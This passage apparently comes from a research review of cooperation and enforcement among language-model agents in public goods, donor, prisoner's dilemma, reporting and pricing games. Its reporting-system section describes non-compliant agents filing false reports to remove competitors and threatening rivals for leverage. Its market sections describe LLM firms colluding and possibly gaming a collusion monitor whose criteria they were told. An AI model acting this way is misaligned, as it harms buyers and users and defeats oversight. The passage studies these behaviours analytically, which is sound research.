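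Ng and Shen attribute the result to second-order free riding, in which agents leave others to pay for punishment. They don't report how often anyone paid for a sanction, and the earnings fit this explanation poorly. Unused sanctions cost nothing, so the market should have done about as well as with messages alone. Instead, honest agents earned 189 in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats arrived, compared with 318 without sanctions. If the agents did punish, an average loss of about two thirds of a unit per agent per round would account for the whole difference. The agents may also have traded less because they feared sanctions. Each institution was run only once, so chance could explain much of the gap.

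The most successful institution was a mediator that could carry out a trade for both sides, so that neither could cheat. Honest agents earned 1,556 with it. They used it for 58 percent of their trades, and no one cheated in the rest. The mediator avoids the second-order problem because nobody has to pay to punish, but only because the experimenters supplied one that everyone could trust and that charged no fee.

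The instructions also made voluntary punishment less likely. The prompt told every agent that it had no loyalty to others, no obligation to cooperate, and no goal except its own payoff. An agent that followed these instructions would punish only if it expected to profit.

### A contrary result and the possible explanations

*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a run in which punishment worked much as it does among people. Without punishment, contributions fell over five rounds from 46 percent of the agents' tokens to zero. With punishment, they started at 49 percent, rose to 56 percent in the second round and stayed there. The agents punished only at the beginning, which is consistent with a credible threat of punishment. However, this is only one run, and contributions that stay at exactly the same level for four rounds could also mean that the agents had stopped reacting to anything. Vallinder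 and Hughes also tested costly punishment in the donor game, where its effect depended on the model.

The simplest explanation for the lack of punishment in the most cooperative groups is that there was no one to punish. None of the GPT-4o or Llama agents contributed five tokens or fewer, so these results don't show how they would treat a free rider. Forcing one agent to contribute nothing for a round would show this, but none of these experiments did so.

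Training may also partly explain why chat models prefer rewards, since companies train them to be helpful and agreeable. In Teo's games without punishment, models trained to follow instructions started with higher contributions than the raw models they were built from. That supports the view that training makes models generous, but Teo doesn't report a similar comparison for punishment. Agreeableness also can't explain why some models punished generous agents or why some groups spent dozens of tokens to impoverish their rivals.

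Punishment raises contributions only if those punished connect a fine in one round to what they should do in the next. Teo's agents apparently did not make this connection. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions fall as they learn that others are free riding. Even when reminded that it was the last round, the largest model rarely changed how much it gave. The o1-mini agent that left the sanctioning group did make the connection, but the lesson it drew was bad for the group. The reshuffled labels probably also weakened punishment, since no agent could follow up on a particular offender.

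The instructions had a large influence in several of these experiments. The marketplace agents were told to be selfish. The instructions for the evolutionary search included a punishment option that the rule-writing prompt left out. A friendlier description of the same game cut o1-mini's free riding by a third.

The models are also old. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B in 2025. The newer GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts in Tran and Yu's experiments, but matching a price cut is often close to the most profitable reply. A model that retaliates when it gives up little profit may still keep its tokens when punishing takes many of them and the whole group shares the benefit.

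## Reputation and strategies passed between generations

In the public goods game, agents must spend tokens to punish a free rider, and most language models were bad at it. In the donor game, an agent can refuse a stingy recipient without spending anything. But no two agents meet twice, so cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others.

### Why an agent's last act is not enough

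Suppose a donor gives up c to help a recipient, who gains a larger benefit b. The simplest way to track reputation is an image score, which goes up when an agent helps and down when it refuses. Donors help anyone whose score is high enough. If everyone follows this rule, an agent that refuses keeps c now but loses b later if its next donor knows its score. Helping is therefore the better choice when qb > c, where q is the probability that the next donor knows the score. In Vallinder and Hughes's version of the game, b is twice c, so helping is better only if donors know the score more than half the time.

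Image scoring ignores who the recipient was, though, so whenever qb > c, an agent earns less by refusing a miser than by helping it. Indiscriminate helpers, the second-order free riders of this game, can therefore spread, which allows stinginess to return.

Accidental failures to help make this worse. In the model from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), donors who intend to help sometimes fail to. Under image scoring, such a donor loses its good standing, and so does anyone who then refuses to help it.

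Stable norms therefore have to excuse justified refusals. When reputations can only be good or bad, theorists have identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable. All eight have the first three rows of this table in common, for a donor that starts in good standing:

| Donor's act | Recipient's standing | Donor's new standing, image scoring | Donor's new standing, stable norms |
|---|---|---|---|
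| Helps | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Depends on the norm |

To apply such a norm, a donor has to know what the recipient did last time and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that.

### Ten generations of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents this information but no norm, and looked at whether one would develop:

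1. Twelve copies of one model each write a one-sentence strategy and receive 10 units.
2. They play 12 rounds. A donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away last time, what share that partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.
3. The six richest agents survive.
4. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and modify this advice into strategies of their own.
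5. The new group of twelve plays again, for ten generations in total.

The agents don't know how many rounds there are, so they can't plan to stop giving in the last one.

The measure of cooperation is the average wealth at the end of a generation. This measure exaggerates differences in generosity because every donation doubles in value. The average would be 10 units if no agent ever gave, about 394 if all of them always gave half of what they had, about 13,000 if they gave 90 percent, and 30,720 if they gave everything.

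Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up richest on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Only Claude's average rose over the generations, though just three of its five runs succeeded. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of initial generosity to succeed. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were the three that started highest. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then fell sharply, and all five GPT-4o runs declined.

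These models date from 2024, so the ranking says little about current ones. The experiments with newer models described below also changed the game.

### How the strategies changed

In one of the Claude runs, a first-generation agent planned to open with 40 percent and then give the average of the three donations it could see, within limits of 10 and 70 percent. A tenth-generation agent had a far more elaborate rule:

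- Open with 62 percent.
- After that, take 76 percent of the recipient's last donation rate, 19 percent of its partner's and 5 percent of the one before, and add 19 points, up to a maximum of 89 percent.
- If the recipient gave less than 24 percent, give less than half, and as little as about a quarter to one that gave nothing.

(It also had small adjustments for chance and for the number of rounds played.)

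Under this rule, each extra unit an agent gives away brings back about 1.5 units if the next donor follows the rule and is equally rich, as long as the maximum doesn't apply. In a very generous population it does, so an agent can give less without receiving less. If everyone else gives 89 percent, an agent can cut its donations to 64 percent and still receive 89 percent from the next donor.

The rule also treats justified refusals worse than unjustified ones. A recipient that gave only 30 percent last time gets about 45 percent if its partner had given nothing, but about 62 percent if its partner had given 90 percent, even though its stinginess was then much harder to excuse. Vallinder and Hughes describe Claude's strategies as increasingly intricate ways of punishing free riders, but this one lacks the feature that a stable norm needs according to the theory.

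GPT-4o's strategies became stingier. A first-generation agent opened by donating 20 percent, and a tenth-generation agent by donating 6 percent. The later agent would raise its donation if it saw anyone give more than half, but it never gave more than 42 percent itself, so a group of agents with this rule could never trigger the increase.

In a second version of the experiment, donors could also pay x units to remove 2x from a recipient. Claude's average wealth rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 percent and Claude agents in 0.06 percent, or only a few times across all five runs. The threat alone may have kept Claude agents generous. But Claude's runs varied so much, both with and without punishment, that the rise in wealth could also be due to chance.

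### Enforcement or generosity?

Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations for Claude's success. Its agents may have been more generous from the start, they may have been better at punishing free riders, or new agents may have tended to make the advice they were given more generous when they rewrote it. In the third case, donations would rise even if survival did not depend on how agents behaved.

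If enforcement worked, generous agents should end up richer than stingy ones and survive more often. Selection favoured generous agents in six of ten generations in the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Six is about what chance would produce, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. New Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Claude's generosity therefore seems to come more from a tendency it already had, which grew as it was passed on, than from enforcement.

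Cooperation grew less in Claude groups when donors saw one round of history instead of three. The agents may have used the longer history to judge refusals, or seeing more donations may have given them a better idea of how generous the group was.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents do arithmetic for pay. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using rewritten copies of a successful agent's instructions. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. To separate selection from biased rewriting, the experiment included a control group in which agents were removed at random. Accuracy in that group still rose from 38 to 67 percent. This smaller rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting alone might produce about half of what looks like adaptation.

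A third version of the market charged agents for the length of their answers but not for mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10 percent, because selection favored agents that wrote less, and those agents also calculated worse.

### Reputation among newer models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also uses the donor game, to analyse when public gossip can support indirect reciprocity among self-interested agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games in which players can gain by cheating. They told every model to maximise its own points.

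Without any additional mechanism, all of the models defected almost every time except GPT-4o, which cooperated about half of the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
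- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them, and its plan is public.
- **Contract:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For the last two, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoff after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

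| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the weakest of the four mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove, however, that full cooperation is an equilibrium under all four if players are patient enough and, for reputation, see enough of the record. Giving players the extra information needed to recognise a justified refusal didn't help and may have done some harm, but the difference between the two reputation scores is within the margin of error.

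The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. With an 80 percent chance of another round, and if partners look only at a player's last move, cooperating benefits the player only when it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least 62.5 percentage points. Punishing defectors harshly can't create that large a difference if the models also often defect against cooperators.

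With contracts and mediators, the payment or the mediator's plan takes effect automatically, so nobody has to decide to punish. The outcome can still be unfair. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

In these games, selection pushed out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when no mechanism made cheating unprofitable. But under repetition, mediation or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal.

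### When agents can single out a cheat

A similar contrast appears in experiments where a model writes complete strategies in advance and a computer then plays them against each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used this method to test four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

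In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four Chinese models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which agents used in matches of 1,000 rounds. The populations started with four agents of each kind, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Cooperative strategies won most often in 6 of 12 combinations. When a different model translated the strategies into code, the number rose to 9.

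Aggressive strategies rarely took over because cooperative strategies usually did not cooperate with them. In the match records, Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other but cooperated with aggressors in only 0.1 percent of rounds. Its aggressive strategies therefore earned 43 percent as much as its cooperative ones and took over in 1 percent of runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressors in 37 percent of rounds, and aggressors took over in 9 percent of runs. Withholding cooperation from aggressors is clearly enforcement, but it depends on meeting the same opponent repeatedly.

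In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the players were anonymous and saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round, so an agent could respond to a cheat only by withdrawing its cooperation from the whole group. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game. The prompt asked for a collective attitude in half of the strategies and a selfish one in the other half.

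The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and attitude of better-paid users. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff and 100 percent for the best.

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
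| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn so much that others copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents.

In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentives. A player that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss is almost twice as large. This larger loss may explain part of the collapse in large groups. To isolate the effect of size, the experimenters would have to raise the multiplier along with the number of players.

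### Punishers assigned by prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave agents that could identify cheats explicit instructions to punish them. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B ate out in two groups of four and split the bill, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

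- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and the cheap one from then on.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who doesn't.
- A moralist does the same and also punishes those who fail to punish.

Moralists address second-order free riding by also treating it as an offence to leave punishment to others. After each meal, agents compared their payoffs with those of others and could change strategy.

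When the prompt left the costs of punishment to the model, reluctant cooperators took over. When the prompt specified a cost of 1 for punishing and 3 or 6 for being punished, reluctant cooperators died out in all four simulations. Moralists took over completely in two of these and coexisted with cooperator-punishers in the other two.

The final mix of strategies depended partly on chance. An agent adopts the strategy of another randomly chosen agent with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the other agent earns. It switches 95 percent of the time if the other earns 3 more, and half the time if they earn the same. Once nobody is left to punish, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so in a population of eight, one strategy can easily replace the other by chance.

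The experiment shows that Llama-3-70B can follow an instruction to punish and that punishment works if the penalty is large enough. It doesn't show that agents would invent such strategies. Moralists could also enforce a harmful rule just as well as a useful one. Boyd and Richerson, whose model these strategies are based on, warn in their paper's title that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)".

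### Losing standing without changing behaviour

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) separated three things that might sustain a norm: what agents expect of each other, whom they choose as partners and what they say to each other. Twelve agents in groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens per round. The models were small and old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B). The prompt assigned each agent a tendency between selfishness and fairness.

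In some conditions, the experimenters privately asked every agent after each round what a typical contribution was and what an acceptable one would be. Asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. When an agent had given one token less than it called acceptable, it gave 0.21 tokens more in the next round on average. However, agents saw their earlier answers when they decided what to contribute, so they may have been staying consistent with a number in the prompt more than following a norm.

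With partner choice, agents rated their groupmates, and those with good ratings were more likely to start the next groups and pick members. Agents that gave less than their groupmates received worse ratings, which weakened their ties and reduced their chance of starting a group. But partner choice raised these agents' next contribution by only about 0.07 tokens, which could be chance, while discussion added another 0.39.

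One reason the reputation system didn't deter free riders may be that poor standing had so little effect on them. Groups excluded fewer than 1 percent of agents, and the rest always found a group to join. The contribution prompt printed by Muralidharan and colleagues also has no separate entry for an agent's ratings, so agents may not have known that their standing had dropped.

The ranking of the three mechanisms depends on which are already in use. Neither discussion nor partner choice reliably raised contributions further when the experimenters had already asked about expectations. Without that question, discussion alone added 2.3 tokens with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 with Llama, and both gains were larger than those from asking about expectations. Partner choice added about 0.8 with both models.

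### Conventions need no punishment

Agents can also converge on a behaviour that none of them would gain by abandoning. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied language-model agents that came to use a shared name. Suppose two agents each earn a point if they choose the same name, and nine in ten agents already use one name while the rest use another. An agent that uses the common name earns 0.9 points per meeting on average, and one that uses the other name earns 0.1. Agents score higher by following the convention, so nobody has to monitor or sanction them.

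In the donor game, by contrast, an agent surrounded by donors earns more by keeping its units, unless the others respond. Agents' ability to settle on common names is therefore not evidence that they could sustain cooperation when some of them cheat.

Agents may settle on a poor outcome even when they have no temptation to cheat. In the berry-planting game described earlier, some groups converged on a colour that none of their members preferred. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by leaving the other to hunt alone. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still regularly failed to choose the stag.

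## Peer reporting and penalties designed by people

The agents that Niranjani and colleagues studied voted for penalties, but there was no authority to impose them. Three experiments from 2026 include one. In two, the agents only face the penalties. In the third, by Ye and Steinhardt, the agents also choose whom to report, and some used this power to get rid of competitors.

### Whom agents report

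Ye and Steinhardt put language-model agents into three simulated environments for up to 15 rounds:

- **Marketing:** 16 to 64 agents each advertise a different product. In every round, 64 simulated users pick their favourite post, and an agent's score is the number of users who picked its post. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and prohibit deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbot competition:** agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies.
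- **Fishery:** 4 to 20 agents share a lake adapted from GovSim. The rules ask for sustainable catches and honesty about them.

Each population mixed compliant and non-compliant agents. In the main version, the non-compliant agents ran on a Qwen3 model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained further on bad advice and insecure code. This training had nothing to do with reporting, but these agents broke the rules in all three environments. Any agent could report another for free. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed the reported agent for the rest of the run.

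In marketing and the chatbot competition, non-compliant agents filed more false reports than accurate ones. One marketing agent planned to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the fishery, non-compliant agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B.

The difference matches the agents' interests. The marketing agents compete for at most 64 picks per round, so removing a rival leaves more for the others whether or not it broke a rule. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes takes fish from everyone, including the agent that reports it. The non-compliant agents broke the fishing rules themselves, so they reported others accurately to protect their own supply of fish, not out of respect for the rules. A marketing agent has no comparable reason to protect users from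 a rival's deceptive advertisement.

Other differences between the environments may have contributed. Fishers saw exactly how much everyone caught, so offences were easy to spot. Offenders were also more common among fishers. A stronger language model checked samples from each environment and found violations by 38 percent of marketing agents, 62 percent of chatbot agents and 70 percent of fishers, so even a random report against a fisher would usually have been accurate. The number of offenders can't be the whole explanation, since they were nearly as common among the chatbot agents. But the chatbot agents were also instructed, in a single sentence, to consider how to improve their standing on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent, which may have encouraged false reports.

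A shared interest in the fish did not guarantee honest reports either. In another version, Ye and Steinhardt told the non-compliant agents that they were in a zero-sum contest and had to win at all costs. Removing every reported fisher was slightly worse in this version than removing fishers at random. Fishers can gain from false reports because the stock can grow by at most 225 fish per round. If half of the fishers are removed, each of the others can take twice as much without depleting the lake. Some agents also threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them, so a reporting system could help offenders keep one another quiet.

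The rate of false reports stayed about the same as the groups grew, although removing one of 64 rivals helps an agent much less than removing one of 16. The agents may not have weighed the benefit of each removal, but even a small benefit was reason enough to file a report, since they gave up nothing by filing it.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others:

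- **Checked:** a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, examines the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** the same, but if the model rejects a report, the system removes the reporter.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score, and the model checks a target only when the combined scores of those who reported it are high enough.
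- **EscRepVote:** the same, but each false report costs the reporter more than the last.

The reliability score in RepVote is (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + false reports). A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check on its own. An agent can keep its score at that level by filing two valid reports for every false one, so 33 of its first 100 reports could be false.

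EscRepVote gives an agent's first false report a weight of 3, its second 6 and its third 9. One false report cuts a new agent's score from 0.67 to 0.33, and a second cuts it to 0.17. To return to its starting score, the agent needs 6 valid reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. To have at least that score after 100 reports, it can make no more than 5 false ones. These penalties resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting human groups, although the first penalty is much harsher.

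Ye and Steinhardt compare the mechanisms by how many times more offenders each removes than random removal would if it removed the same share of compliant agents. They average this ratio over a run, and a value of 1 is no better than chance.

| Environment and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, trained on bad advice and insecure code | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
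| Marketing, told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, told to file false reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained on bad advice and insecure code | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, told to file false reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained on bad advice and insecure code | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
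| Fishery, told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, told to file false reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best when agents had instructions to file false reports, because it removed the agents that lied. It also removed compliant agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checking model had wrongly rejected. In marketing, with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote had removed about the same share of offenders by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. It came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, which makes it the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

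A mechanism can score well on this measure while removing few offenders. One that steadily removes 10 percent of offenders and 1 percent of compliant agents scores 10, while one that removes 90 percent of offenders and 20 percent of compliant agents scores only 4.5. Many of the differences in the table could also be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment in the first row with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 instead of 2.76.

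### A public rulebook for a divided market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no role in enforcement. It used the market from Lin and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which two firms decide how much to produce of two goods. Each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper good is different for each firm. Prices fall as output rises. The firms can avoid competing if each makes only its cheaper good.

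The experiment compared a market without rules, a written prohibition of collusion in each firm's prompt, and an institution with a public rulebook. In the institution, an ordinary program checked the quantities for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. A firm that showed these signs first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every round, the firms received a notice about what the program monitored, their current status and how to return to good standing.

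GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per condition.

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

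The prohibition alone changed very little. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents had a higher collusion score with the prohibition (3.60) than without any rules (2.93). The institution lowered the score for all six pairings.

The fines were large enough to deter collusion if the program imposed them often. With the demand and costs from the original experiment, each firm earns about 1,444 per round at competitive quantities and 1,800 if the two divide the market perfectly, a gain of 356. The smallest fine takes 630 of the 1,800, so dividing the market is unprofitable if the program fines a firm in more than about 56 percent of rounds. At the highest fine rate, the threshold is 20 percent. Firms received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

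It's less clear that buyers benefited. The collusion score measures how concentrated each good's production is and how much each firm specialises, compared with competitive quantities. The program monitors the same two things, and firms learn this from the notices. A firm could therefore avoid fines and improve the score by making slightly more of the good that costs it more to produce.

The score can also be high when prices are below the competitive level. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the original experiment often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That adds up to 85 units of each good, compared with 73 under competition, so buyers pay 57.50 instead of 63.30. This would still count as severe collusion under the score. Profits fell by 16 percent under the institution, but fines may account for part of that drop.

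The comparison with the written prohibition also changes two things at once, because the institution provides specific feedback as well as fines. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much effect the feedback has by itself.

### Damages that grow with the overcharge

Garra measured the effect on prices directly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the pricing game. The first intervention added a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from the sellers' profits. The third added another seller, which picked a random price close to 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods, with seven runs for each wording of the instructions.

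| Intervention | Price, profit wording | Price, undercutting wording | Nash price for the two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The damages are based on economist Joseph Harrington's model of how a cartel sets prices when an authority might catch it. In that model, fixed fines alone don't change the price the cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. If a cartel pays the same fine at a price of 1.60 as at 1.90, the fine gives it no reason to prefer the lower price, though a large enough fine could deter the cartel from forming. Garra didn't run a version with fixed fines, so the experiment doesn't test this part of the model.

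A seller's overcharge is the amount by which its price exceeds the Nash price, times the units it sold. Each period, 15 percent of the overcharge goes into a running total, which otherwise shrinks by a tenth per period. The regulator then multiplies this total by a probability of detection and deducts the result from the seller's profit. The probability depends mainly on how high prices have been over the last 25 periods. At the monopoly price, the deduction eventually reaches about 16 of each seller's profit of 34. This leaves each seller with about 17, less than the 22 it would earn at the Nash price.

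A more moderate cartel would still be profitable. By the same formula, two sellers that both charged 1.65 would keep about 27 each, so a cartel that understood the rule would price well above the 1.51 that these sellers charged. The sellers didn't know the rule and saw only their reduced profits. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they suspected a regulator. They may simply have lowered their prices in response to disappointing profits.

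The results are tentative because each condition had only seven runs, and Garra's statistical tests compare the two wordings with each other, not each intervention with the baseline. With the undercutting wording, prices were already below the Nash price and rose slightly under both the warning and the damages.

The third seller lowered prices the most. It takes customers from the others but can't punish them, because it never responds to what they charge. Garra points out that adding a real competitor is a much bigger intervention than monitoring a market.

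### Who does the enforcing?

| Experiment | Who detects offences | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Steinhardt, simplest mechanism | Other agents | The agent that files the report | Removal |
| Ye and Steinhardt, other mechanisms | Other agents | A small language model | Removal |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A program that monitors quantities | A program that applies the public rulebook | Warnings, fines and suspension |
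| Garra, damages | A formula applied to prices and sales | The same formula | Deductions from profit |

Agents had full control over enforcement only under Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism, which was also the easiest to abuse. In their other mechanisms, agents provided tips and an outside authority handled the rest of the enforcement. In the two market experiments, an outside authority handled all of it, so those experiments did not test whether agents would restrain one another.

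An outside authority needs information that agents might already have. Garra's regulator has to know the Nash price, and therefore the sellers' costs and the demand for their products. Real regulators often have to estimate costs and demand, and this also limits the regret audit of Hartline and colleagues. Peer reports can help when agents notice offences that a regulator would miss, but only if agents have a reason to report them accurately.

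In all three experiments, offenders lose profit or their place, but agents give up nothing to report them, and the designers supply the checking. If agents had to give something up to monitor one another, second-order free riding would become a problem again. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose paying agents to monitor one another, funded by the fees agents pay to use the system. They prefer fees to fines because it may be impossible to fine an agent that can leave and return under another identity.

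Rejoining under a new name would also undermine the reliability scores. After two false reports, an agent in EscRepVote needs 18 valid ones to regain its starting score, but a new name could restore it immediately. Brin's demand that each AI have a fixed identity would prevent this.

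## Whether cooperation extends to people and agents outside the group

In the public goods, shared-resource and donor games, the agents' actions affect only players, so a high score is not evidence of concern for outsiders.

An experimenter could add an outsider to a cooperation game by adding one term to the payoffs. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, four players who contribute everything turn 80 tokens into 128, a gain of 48. Suppose each contributed token also took one token from a bystander. The players would still gain 48, but the bystander would lose 80. The average contribution would look as good as before, and any player who punished low contributors would help enforce the harm. Comparing contributions with and without the extra term would show whether agents take the bystander into account.

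The outsiders in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation were users, whom the rules protected from deceptive advertisements. But the non-compliant agents mostly used the reporting system to get rid of competitors.

### What a cartel costs its buyers

In the pricing game the outsiders are the buyers. With logit demand, the consumer surplus per potential buyer is

μ × ln[exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

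With the standard parameters, consumer surplus per potential buyer is 0.25 × ln(8.24 + 8.24 + 1) = 0.715 at the Nash price and 0.25 × ln(1.35 + 1.35 + 1) = 0.327 at the monopoly price. The table shows the results for a market with 1,000 potential buyers.

| Per period | Both charge the Nash price | Both charge the monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who buy | 943 | 730 | −213 |
| Consumer surplus | 715 | 327 | −388 |
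| Sellers' joint profit | 446 | 675 | +229 |
| Surplus and profit together | 1,161 | 1,002 | −159 |

Most of the buyers' loss comes from the higher price. The 730 people who still buy pay 0.45 more each, or 330 in total. The other 213 would have bought at the Nash price but no longer do, and together they lose 58. The sellers lose the 101 in profit they would have made from those 213 people, so their net gain is 229.

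Buyers gain from the price cuts that a cartel punishes. If one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66, consumer surplus rises from 327 to 458 for that period, and a price war at the Nash price raises it to 715. Buyers get these lower prices less often as sellers become more reliable at deterring each other from cutting prices.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Their data covered every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

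No public record shows which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were and how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

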